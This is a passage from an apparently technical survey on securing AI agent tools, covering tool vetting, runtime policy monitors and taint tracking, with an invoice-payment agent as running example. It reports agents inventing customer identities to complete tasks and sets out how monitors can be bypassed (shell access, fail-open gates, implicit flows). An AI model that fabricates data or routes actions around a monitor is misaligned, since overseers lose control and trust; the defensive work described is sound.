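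The same problem appears on a larger scale in *My Credentials, Please*, where source analysis flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers for potential vulnerabilities. A company that rejected every flagged server would rule out about two-thirds of them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) suggests a better approach, which uses source analysis to find suspicious paths in the code and then runs the tool to see whether they can be exploited. This method raised no false alarms on 130 servers without known vulnerabilities and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones. The test concerned accidental weaknesses, though, and deliberately hidden behaviour may be harder to trigger.

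Sixteen tools are too few to establish how well any of these levels works. The third level made 14 correct decisions and the fourth made 13, a difference of one tool. Even if the tools were a random sample, rejecting six of the eight malicious ones would be consistent with a true coverage from about 35% to 97%, and rejecting none of the eight harmless ones would be consistent with a true rate of wrongful rejection as high as 37%. The sample wasn't random, and three of the malicious tools were variants of the same GitHub client. The study is useful mainly for showing how each kind of evidence can change a decision.

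A larger study gives little reason to rely on a clean scan. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent follows to use tools. Three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two people also judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. When the results are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample was drawn, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those the two people thought needed review. The static-analysis scanner caught the smallest share but also raised the fewest false alarms.

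### Finding weaknesses in honest code

A tool written in good faith can also be badly written. Suppose the company's own developers write a lookup tool that pastes the supplier's name directly into a database command. An outsider could then put their own command in the name field of an invoice, and the agent would pass it to the tool.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for faults of this kind. The scanner finds functions marked as tools, treats their inputs as untrusted and traces those inputs to dangerous operations, such as running a command. It also checks MCP configuration files for exposed passwords and overly broad file access. On 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms. Agent Audit scanned 22,000 lines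 of code in less than a second, so a team could run it on every change.

The researchers built both the scanner and the benchmark, which probably inflates the result. Agent Audit also tracks data only within a single function and analyzes other languages much less deeply than Python.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, ran a tougher test on the code of an agent itself, meaning the software that builds prompts, dispatches tool calls and checks permissions. They collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, along with the faulty code as it stood before each fix. They wrote rules based on the 229 earlier advisories and tested them on the 217 later ones:

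| Analyser | Coverage with standard rules | Coverage with agent-specific rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring was generous because it counted any warning in a file that the fix had changed as a detection. With the new rules, called ClawAudit, each analyser produced more than 3,400 findings on the current version of OpenClaw. Only 6 of the 50 findings that the researchers inspected were real, a precision of 12%.

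Standard rules miss so much because they were designed for web applications. A typical rule follows a value from a web request to a database command or a web page. In an agent, the untrusted value may instead come from the model's output, a retrieved document or stored memory, and it may cause harm by entering a prompt. In one OpenClaw fault, the software copied the name of the agent's working folder into the model's instructions, so anyone who could name the folder could write part of those instructions. A rule that only follows values from web requests would miss this fault.

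Many agent faults also consist of a missing check, and an analyser can detect this only if its rules describe the check. Agent developers write their own functions for cleaning prompts or blocking private network addresses, and standard rules don't include their names. Even the new rules caught at most half of the cases where the fault was an incomplete list of forbidden items. Code with an incomplete list looks the same as code with a complete one, so a reviewer has to know what should be on the list.

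### Admitting a tool but limiting its effects

Source analysis has particular trouble with tools whose effects depend on their inputs. A tool that writes files could write to the project folder or overwrite the user's settings, and the code alone doesn't determine which. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, combine source analysis with small sandboxes, which check an operation just before it happens. Their method has four steps:

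1. An analyser lists the tool's possible effects in a synopsis. For example, the synopsis might record that the text given to the tool can reach both a file and the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each risky operation in its own sandbox.
3. The analyser runs again to confirm that no risky operation lacks a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the sandbox's settings.
4. For each call, the client compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task and sends suitable settings, such as permission to write only in the project folder.

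The researchers tested this in three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one. In one, a file-writing tool secretly reported usage statistics over the network, which mattered only when the user was working on confidential code. The combined method allowed all three acceptable versions and blocked all three harmful ones. Source analysis alone also blocked the harmful versions, but blocked one acceptable version too. A single sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server blocked only one harmful version, along with the acceptable version of the same scenario.

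With only three scenarios, this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. The prototype works only for tools written in Rust and depends on developers being willing to add the sandboxes. It also assumes that someone has supplied a correct policy. The analysis does not cover what happens after a tool passes work to an outside database or web service, where many business tools have their most important effects.

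### When the tool runs on someone else's server

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 3,007 (16%) gave a remote address but no software package or link to source code. A customer of such a server can't read its code or trace its system calls. Publishing the source code only partly solves this. Shen and colleagues note that MCP gives a client no way to verify that a tool's implementation is still the one the client approved.

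Remote attestation can close part of this gap. As *They don't care about this* (2026) explains, special hardware on the server computes a hash of the loaded program and signs the result. The customer compares this hash with the one expected for the approved version. To obtain the expected hash, somebody still has to audit and compile the source code. Doing so takes more time and skill than most users have. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) adds that attestation establishes only which program is running, so malicious code already in the approved version would pass. A vendor that wants to keep its code private could perhaps let an independent auditor examine it and publish the hash.

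Few customers can rely on this yet. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to MCP, acknowledges that today's public servers don't publish the documents it requires. But the host can enforce one of its rules without the vendor's help. Admitting a server does not admit all its tools, so the host keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and blocks a call to any other tool before sending it.

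Customers can also test a remote tool from outside, preferably with the vendor's permission and a test account. *Exposed by Design* (2026) could run its full set of tests on only 414 of 640 internet-facing servers, because the others rejected the probes, gave unusable replies or had gone offline. Such a test can show what a tool returns and which visible records it changes, but not whether the vendor keeps a copy of the data. Customers should therefore send a remote tool only data they are willing to let the vendor keep.

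### Deciding on the bank-details tool

The vendor runs the supplier server on its own machines and doesn't publish the code. Suppose the description of `edit_bank_details` reads "Update a supplier's bank account", and the schema has fields for a supplier number and an account number. Both are accurate, and the reviewer can already see from them that a call can redirect payments.

The system calls happen on the vendor's machines, where the company can't trace them. The company can instead ask for a test account with invented suppliers, change an account number there and see what happens. Suppose the change takes effect at once, without confirmation. The source code is unavailable, but at best it would confirm that the tool matches its description.

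None of this evidence suggests that the tool is malicious or faulty. An employee who maintains supplier records needs this function. The danger comes from combining it with the invoice agent's other abilities.

ToolGuardian handles such combinations in a second stage, which checks calls against a profile of what the current task permits. In one example, a database tool and a GitHub client are each acceptable, but the rules block an update to GitHub after the agent has read database records, because the records could leave the company. The system correctly classified all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with multi-step workflows. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score shows mainly that the rules work as intended. When they removed the combination rules from the risk-score version, it wrongly allowed four of the eight workflows.

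The company should reject `edit_bank_details` for the invoice agent, which can do its whole job with `find_supplier`. A reviewer could decide this in minutes from the tool's description and the list of what the agent can already do. An honest description can be enough to reject a tool, so the company can save the more demanding levels of evidence for tools it wants, which always need more than a description.

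The company should permit only `find_supplier` on that server and ask the vendor for a read-only credential. Then a mistake in the host's settings alone would not let the agent change an account number. If the company later wants to automate changes to bank details, it can admit the tool that makes them to a separate, fixed workflow. Before each change, an employee would phone the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the email.

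## Enforcing a policy on each action while the agent runs

Permitting only `find_supplier` on the supplier server is a small runtime policy, because the host has to check every call against a list of allowed tools. But the invoice agent also needs `send_payment`, and whether a payment is acceptable depends on the amount, the supplier and whether a manager approved it. A list of tool names can't cover these conditions, so a runtime monitor has to examine each call as the agent proposes it.

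### One payment call, step by step

Suppose the agent has read an invoice from Northfield Paper and proposes calling `send_payment` with supplier number 118 and an amount of $2,400. The monitor must first intercept the call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) does this by patching the software libraries that pass the model's output to the agent. When the output contains a tool call, the patched library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway and pauses the agent until the gateway responds.

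The pause matters because a monitor that reacts after an action can be too late. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested AgentSentinel, which watches events on the agent's machine and kills any process that does something harmful. In 24 of 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the full damage had occurred.

Next, the monitor gathers context. FORGE, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), collects facts about the call and its arguments, the identity and roles behind it, and the earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced it. It waits until its record of those events is up to date. Otherwise, it might block the payment because the record did not yet include the manager's approval from a moment earlier.

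FORGE then evaluates its rules, which can produce an "allow", a "deny", both or neither. A "deny" overrides an "allow". If the rules produce neither, FORGE applies the company's chosen default.

An allowed payment goes ahead. Aegis can ask a person to decide on a call that looks risky but breaks no firm rule. The agent stays paused while the gateway shows the reviewer the call's full arguments, and the library checks for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. Aegis then signs a record of the decision that includes a hash of the previous record, so if someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one.

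None of this covers actions that bypass the monitor. If the invoice agent also had a shell tool, it might contact the bank directly, and Aegis would have no `send_payment` call to examine. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee applies only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the rules are accurate.

The monitor's response to a violation also affects how much work gets done. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, compared five responses on a benchmark in which every task was under attack:

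| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the agent's current action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The same agent completed 61.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it. An explanation helps the agent find another way to do its job, but does not by itself stop the agent from making the forbidden call.

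### What each design can check

The simplest monitors apply rules to a single call. Aegis searches all the text in a call's arguments, however deeply nested, for 22 patterns associated with attacks such as database injection. It also checks the arguments against a schema written by the company. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test suite and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing an innocent "or". The attacks used well-known techniques, which such patterns describe well. A call that gives Northfield Paper a new account number would probably match none of the patterns.

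AgentSpec and Progent also work on single calls. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that run when the agent proposes a particular action, and Progent turns a policy into a list of permitted calls for each tool. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a written rule. AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 80 harmless runs, while Progent caught 40 and wrongly flagged 47. Many violations depended on the order of calls, such as using a file before validating it, and the researchers chose these runs to test their own system, which handles order. On two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to identify the violation, AgentSpec's F1 was within about two points of their system's.

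FORGE can apply rules to the whole history of a session. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for deriving new facts from known ones. The company might write:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, s), not Approved(a).
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, s), BankDetailsChanged(s),
           not ConfirmedByPhone(s).
```

The first rule denies action `a` if it is a payment to supplier `s` that nobody has approved. The second denies a payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed, unless an employee has confirmed the change by phone. The second rule would stop Tuesday's fraud at the payment step, but only if the monitor has a record of the change. If another agent edited the bank details last week, the edit won't appear in today's session, so the company would have to supply `BankDetailsChanged` from the supplier database, which FORGE allows because it accepts facts from outside the session.

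Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval rule on a system of agents that consults drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. When FORGE enforced the rule, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mostly because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

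Some requirements are hard to reduce to facts, such as whether a customer really agreed to a charge. A language model can judge these from the conversation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a written policy into a workflow graph. Before the agent answers each user message, a second model works out which step the conversation has reached and suggests the next one. The researchers tested this on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over the three.

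The gain was largest for the phone company, from 19% to 61%. A monitor that checked only record-changing calls reached 20% there. Phone troubleshooting follows a fixed order, and many of its steps change no company record, so such a monitor has nothing to intercept when the agent skips one. However, PolicyGuide is only advisory. After each user message, it removes the first unauthorised change but lets later ones through until the next message, so an agent that immediately repeated a forbidden payment would succeed.

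VIGIL gives the language model the smaller role of translating written rules into a formal language. A solver then checks the recorded run against the translated rules. On the 152 runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations and flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs. A language model that read each run and judged it directly caught 48 violations and flagged 5 harmless runs. VIGIL has no evidence of what happens inside a script, so it missed a case in which the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required a check in between.

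AgentBouncer monitors requests to the operating system, where such actions are visible. The operating system holds each request to open a file, start a program or use the network until AgentBouncer allows or blocks it. In one test, a tool that checked software patches also secretly tried to delete a system password file. Under AgentSpec, the deletion went ahead because no rule matched the call. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. Across 340 attacks on a coding agent, it reduced the share that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded did things that were not clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a configuration file.

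This design would help the invoice agent less, because the vendor's server changes the bank details on the vendor's own machine. AgentBouncer could still examine the outgoing web request and its contents, but they would contain little information that isn't already in the tool call.

### Why model calls dominate the cost

The published overheads use different units, so they don't give a direct ranking:

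| System | What it examines | Measured overhead | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' Aegis | One call's name and arguments | 8.3 ms (median) | Tool call |
| Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE | The call and the session's history | Under 7% more time, under 4% more cost | Customer-service task, averaged over three models |
| Li and colleagues' VIGIL | The recorded run | 4.38 s | Whole run |
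| Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer | System calls and network requests | 79% more time, 38% more cost | Coding task |

Some of FORGE's results are less favourable than its averages. One of the three models took 8% longer on the airline tasks with FORGE. In a separate test of rules about sensitive documents, scenarios took an average of 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with FORGE, compared with 5.3 seconds without it.

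Evaluating a rule is fast because it only requires comparing a few stored facts. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. A language model takes seconds because it has to process a long prompt and then generate an answer piece by piece. In VIGIL, a single model call to translate the rules takes 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds, and the solver takes 0.27. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse, which would remove most of the delay.

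AgentBouncer shows how much time and money avoiding model calls can save. An average coding task involved 28,167 decisions about system calls and network requests. A list of 60 general permissions settled almost 97% of them, and reusing earlier decisions settled nearly all the rest. Only 7.8 decisions per task went to the language model, but at 3.3 seconds each, they took about 25 of the 47 seconds that AgentBouncer added. If every decision had gone to the model, one task would have needed about 25 hours of model time and cost $13.

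At these rates, checking all of the invoice company's 20,000 daily tool calls with Aegis-style rules would add less than three minutes of delay in total. Sending every call to AgentBouncer's model would add about 18 hours in total, or 33 seconds to a run of ten calls. This would cost only about $10 a day, so delay is the bigger problem. A sensible monitor would use rules to decide most calls and send a model only the few that need judgement.

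When a policy blocks an action, the agent has to make extra model calls to read the refusal, reconsider and propose something else. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of FORGE's overhead to these calls.

### Where the rules come from

Most company policies exist only as ordinary text, so someone has to turn them into rules. VeriGuard automates much of this before the agent runs:

1. A language model writes a policy function in Python, along with formal constraints that the function must satisfy.
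2. The system lists ambiguities in the original request and asks the user to resolve them.
3. It generates tests, runs them and revises the function until they pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.
4. A program verifier tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the system uses the error to revise the function.

The last step tries to prove a statement of this form:

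`{precondition} policy function {postcondition}`

The proof shows that if the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition will hold when it finishes. For payments, the precondition might be that the amount is a positive number, and the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if the amount is at most $10,000 and a manager has approved the payment. The proof covers every possible amount, not just the ones someone tested. It is done in advance, so the monitor only has to run the function on each call.

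The proof doesn't show that the constraints match what the company wanted. A language model wrote them, so a person has to check them, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge. At runtime, a second language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data. If it misreads the amount, even a correct function will make the wrong decision. For `send_payment`, the host could avoid this by passing the arguments directly to the function.

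VeriGuard stopped every attack in the security benchmark with all four models tested. A simple check by a language model given the same information also stopped every attack, although the agents generally completed fewer tasks with it. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that VeriGuard's proof improved security.

Translation can go wrong without causing an obvious error. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) observe that language models usually produce formal text with valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. That benchmark used a language for describing planning problems, so the rate for payment rules could be quite different. But the same problem can occur in any formal language, because software accepts a well-formed rule whether or not it matches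 the policy.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a written rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a violation when an agent moved a single appointment. Wrongly narrowing a rule would be more dangerous. If a translation of "every payment over $1,000 needs approval" added the word "international", most of the company's large payments would go through unapproved, and no alarm would reveal the error.

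People also make mistakes when they write these checks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote short programs, called gates, that compare a proposed change with an airline's database before allowing it. Their cancellation gate blocked changes 161 times, always correctly, but only 2 of their baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct.

When a written policy is translated into rules, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancies. Sometimes the source text contradicts itself. VIGIL found that a set of agent instructions published by Cloudflare prohibited passing secrets through the command line but included an example that did so. A person has to decide whether the company meant the rule or the example.

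### When a tool changes but its rules don't

These evaluations mostly used fixed sets of tools, so they don't measure how rules cope with changes. The way rules match calls makes the main effects fairly predictable, however. A rule usually identifies a tool by name and reads particular arguments. If no rule matches a call, the default decides:

| Change | Allow by default | Deny by default |
|---|---|---|
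| The vendor adds `edit_bank_details` | The agent can change bank accounts | The monitor blocks the new tool |
| The vendor renames `find_supplier` to `get_supplier` | Lookups continue, but rules for the old name no longer apply | Invoices stop until someone updates the rules |
| `send_payment` gains a `currency` argument | A limit of 10,000 may apply to any currency | The same, unless the rule rejects unknown arguments |

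Denying by default is better for the bank-details tool because it blocks the tool even if nobody notices the change. But it can also stop work when a change is harmless. Renaming a lookup tool would halt invoice processing, though the failure would be obvious. If the payment tool were renamed under an allow-by-default policy, payments would continue without the approval rule.

Denying requests by default can keep an agent with varied work from completing most of its tasks. Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and denied every request that the 60 general permissions did not cover. No attack succeeded, but the coding agent completed only 8.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 72.9%, because it could not save changes to the source code. Joos and Pradel suggest that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The invoice agent fits that description, since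 it needs only three tools.

A new argument can make a permitted tool unsafe. Suppose `send_payment` gains an optional `pay_to_account` argument that overrides the account on file. A rule that checks only the amount and the approval would allow the call. The company's rules should therefore list the permitted arguments as well as the permitted tools.

A changed argument can also make the monitor fail. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open, so if a gate's program crashes, the call goes ahead. A gate that expects an argument called `amount` might crash when the vendor renames it `total`, and the payment would go through unchecked. For payments, blocking the call and alerting someone would be safer.

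VIGIL translates rules using the tool and argument names that appear in the run, and reports any part of a rule that it can't connect to them. A rule about a renamed tool might appear in that report, but so might a rule about payments in a run that made no payment. The report is therefore only a partial warning, and someone would still have to work out why a rule was listed.

### Whether agents finish the job when a monitor blocks them

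A study of τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, seems to suggest that blocking bad actions does little good. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 customer-service episodes with two small open models. In one of their designs, a verifier with the company's policy checked each action and could reject it with an explanation. It stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the share of tasks that the agents completed safely stayed below 5%. A task counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule at any step:

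| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were no higher without the verifier, so it did not cause the low rates. Overall completion hardly changed either. The main drawback of the checks was extra computation, as agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, although it includes the tokens used by a separate planning step.

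The most common violation was inventing a customer's identity. In one case, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task and received full marks from the benchmark. An audit found made-up identifiers or similar faults in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes. This seems inconsistent with the verifier stopping 94% of bad actions, unless it failed to recognise most of these faults. The verifier was the same small model as the agent and judged actions from text alone.

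Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it. Two studies on τ²-Bench had more encouraging results. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. On airline tasks where it blocked at least one action, success rose by 31 percentage points.

Reddy and colleagues' gates raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The gates added no model calls. Without them, 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong and produced no error message. The airline's tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy prohibited. Blocking a forbidden cancellation therefore also preserved the agent's chance of finishing the task correctly. In one task where a customer lied to get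 a refund, the gated agents succeeded in all 16 attempts because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's story. Agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

The gates did not help with the shop, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A gate also cannot make an agent find a better plan. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

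The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Sah and colleagues | Palumbo and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Two small open models | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mainly GPT-4o mini |
| Checker | The same small model, reading text | Formal rules over the session's history | Programs that read the database |
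| What counts as success | A correct result with no violation at any step | Meeting the benchmark's criteria | A correct result |

The studies probably seem to conflict mostly because they define success differently. On the benchmark's ordinary measure, Sah and colleagues' verifier changed completion by −3.4 to +0.6 percentage points, so enforcement did little harm even in that study. Applying their strict audit to the other two studies might lower those success rates considerably.

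The type of checker probably matters too, since the rules and gates checked specific conditions against records, while the small model had to interpret a conversation. The strength of the agent's model seems to matter less. When Reddy and colleagues ran the same gates with the much stronger GPT-5.2, success rose by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for GPT-4o mini. None of the three studies compared a model-based checker with fixed rules on these customer-service tasks, so it is unclear how much the type of checker contributes.

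Enforcing a policy can make an agent less successful at ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, FORGE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE's rules restricted which data could influence an action, and legitimate tasks often need data from outsiders, as the invoice agent's do.

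For that agent, the company should use fixed rules that check its approval and supplier records. When a rule blocks a payment, the monitor should return the reason to the agent and let it hand the invoice to an employee. Sah and colleagues also propose rejecting any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. That would block an invented supplier number, but an account number copied from a fraudulent email would pass because the email was itself a tool result. To catch that, the monitor needs a record of each value's source and whether the company trusts that source.

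## Following data at runtime, and what taint tracking shows about the cost

Taint tracking keeps such a record by labelling each value when it enters a program and updating the labels as the program computes. For two decades, researchers have measured how much this slows ordinary programs. Early trackers made programs around 30 times slower, while a recent one added only 9% to their running time. Tracking should slow an agent even less, because agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. Labelling the model's output is harder, because anything the model has read can influence anything it writes.

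### How labels move through a program

Suppose an invoice leaves out the delivery fee, which the company takes from its own price list:

```
amount = read_email("amount")
total  = amount + delivery_fee
send_payment(118, total)
```

*libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) divides tracking into three parts, and this program has one on each line. The first line contains a source, a place where data of interest enters. The tracker labels `amount` untrusted because a stranger wrote the email. The second line requires propagation, since `total` depends on `amount` and needs a label too. The third line contains a sink, where the tracker checks labels before the program does something consequential. A policy might block the payment here or require a manager's approval.

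The delivery fee is trusted and the amount is not, so the tracker needs a rule for combining their labels. Researchers call this rule a join and write it as ⊔:

`trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted`

One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, however many trusted inputs go with it.

Labels can also record who may read a value. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use sets of people for this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If Ana and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Chen may read a bank statement, only Ben may read a summary of both. The join is the intersection of the two sets. For labels that list everyone who could have written a document, the join is the union, because any of those people could have influenced the summary.

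### From 30 times slower to 9%

A processor adds two numbers with one instruction. A taint tracker also has to find both numbers' labels, join them and store the resulting label, so one instruction becomes several. It adds this work to almost every instruction that moves or combines data.

Newsome and Song's *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* introduced TaintCheck in 2005 to catch attacks that overwrite a program's memory. TaintCheck did not need source code, but later researchers put its slowdown at more than 30 times. Dytan, from 2007, let users choose what to track and how, but Kemerlis and colleagues reported that it made compressing a file with gzip take 30 times as long.

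Their own tracker, libdft, was much faster. Its slowdown on common utilities ranged from 1.14 times for tar, which mostly reads and writes files, to 6.03 times for bzip2, which computes almost constantly. Part of that slowdown came not from tracking labels but from Pin, the tool libdft uses to insert its tracking code into a running program. Pin alone slowed the MySQL database by 1.64 times.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought taint tracking to Android phones and reports an overhead of 14% on CaffeineMark, a processor-intensive benchmark. The journal version (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) reports 32%. Both figures are reductions in a score that roughly measures instructions per second, so they understate the extra running time. A score 32% lower means that the same work takes about 48% longer. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average increase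 of 9% in running time across utilities, servers and standard processor benchmarks.

| Tracker | Test | Time taken, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dytan | Compressing with gzip | 30 |
| libdft | Command-line utilities | 1.14 to 6.03 |
| libdft | Apache and MySQL servers | 1.25 to 4.83 |
| libdft | JavaScript tests in Firefox | About 14 |
| TaintDroid, 2010 | CaffeineMark | About 1.16 |
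| TaintDroid, 2014 | CaffeineMark | About 1.48 |
| HardTaint | Utilities, servers and processor benchmarks | 1.09 |

The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, and progress was less steady than it looks in the table. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2023) still cited slowdowns of more than tenfold on large programs as a reason to doubt that the technique was usable.

TaintDroid's overhead rose from 14% to 32% mainly because Android got faster, not because the tracker got worse. Between the two studies, Android gained a compiler that translated apps into faster code while they ran. The compiler removed much of the other work, so tracking became a larger share of what remained. With the compiler switched off, the 2014 overhead was 18%. A phone with both the compiler and TaintDroid still scored about three times as high as one with neither.

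Taint tracking slows a program much less when the program spends its time waiting. In 2010, TaintDroid added 10 milliseconds to the time it took to set up a phone call, which nobody would notice next to the seconds the network needs. libdft barely slowed an Apache server that was sending large files over a slow connection. Tracking should similarly add little noticeable delay to an agent that is waiting for a model's reply.

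### How the faster trackers saved time

TaintDroid kept one label for each variable in an app, each message between apps and each file, rather than one for every byte. It let Android's built-in libraries run untracked and labelled their results afterwards. In a test that only exchanged messages of 100 items, phones were 230% slower with one label per message and up to 475% slower with one per byte.

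Some trackers also save time by switching to a shorter version of the code in the common case, when none of the data in use has a label. In a related approach, libdft uses tracking code without branches, so that Pin can insert it directly into the program instead of calling a separate function each time. This reduced running time on a standard benchmark by 11% to 15%, and quicker access to each thread's labels brought the total saving to about 30%.

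Before the program runs, HardTaint uses static analysis to work out which values the tracker must record and which it can calculate later. For example, if the program copies an address and then subtracts four, recording the original address is enough. This analysis reduced the share of instructions to trace from 70% to 11%, and the overhead from 79% to 9%. During the run, a tracing feature built into Intel processors records the necessary values, and a second machine uses them to work out the labels, so much of the remaining computation happens on that machine.

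### What they gave up

HardTaint's reports arrive an average of 0.58 seconds after the event. That is fast enough to investigate a leak but too late to stop a payment, unless the program waits for the result at each sink.

A more basic loss is influence that involves no copying. Consider a program that handles a secret digit:

```
if secret_digit == 7:
    copy = 7
```

The value assigned to `copy` is a constant, so a tracker that follows only direct transfers gives it no label. Yet anyone who finds a 7 in `copy` has learned the secret, and ten such tests, one for each possible value, can copy any digit. Researchers call this an implicit flow. Neither libdft nor TaintDroid tracks implicit flows, and Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a truly malicious app could use them to escape detection.

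One remedy is to label everything that a branch affects, but a large part of any program depends on some earlier branch, so labels spread to data that has almost nothing to do with the source. Dytan offered this tracking as an option, and its developers found that it often caused the amount of labelled data to explode. Hough and Bell, in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, likewise note that earlier attempts greatly reduced precision, and propose narrower rules for which effects of a branch should count.

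Over-tainting can also happen without implicit flows. TaintDroid originally tracked the IMSI, a number that identifies a phone's subscriber. The IMSI begins with country and network codes, which Android uses constantly as settings. Each message had only one label, so when an app put one of these codes in a message, the label applied to everything in it and soon spread through the phone. The researchers turned off IMSI tracking for their 2010 study of 30 popular apps. With the remaining sources, TaintDroid flagged 105 connections, all of which contained the private data it reported. Of these, 37 were clearly legitimate, such as sending a location to download a map.

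### One email labels the whole conversation

In an ordinary program, the tracker can examine each instruction to work out which inputs affect the result. It can't do this for a language model, which processes the task, the tool definitions and all earlier messages as one text, any part of which may influence any word of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore adopt the cautious rule of giving each reply the join of the labels on all of the model's input so far.

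Under this rule, the invoice agent's conversation starts out trusted because it contains only the company's instructions. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, every later reply is untrusted, including each tool call the model proposes. A policy that allows payments only from trusted calls will block every payment after that. The label is correct, since the email could have influenced the call, but it doesn't distinguish an honest invoice from an attack.

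FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the model's conversation. Its planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step, checks the label on each tool result. If a result would make the conversation less trusted, the planner stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

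Someone still has to read the invoice. FIDES uses a second, quarantined model for this, which has no tools and returns its answer in another variable. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary planner that tracks labels but hides nothing:

| Step | Ordinary planner | FIDES |
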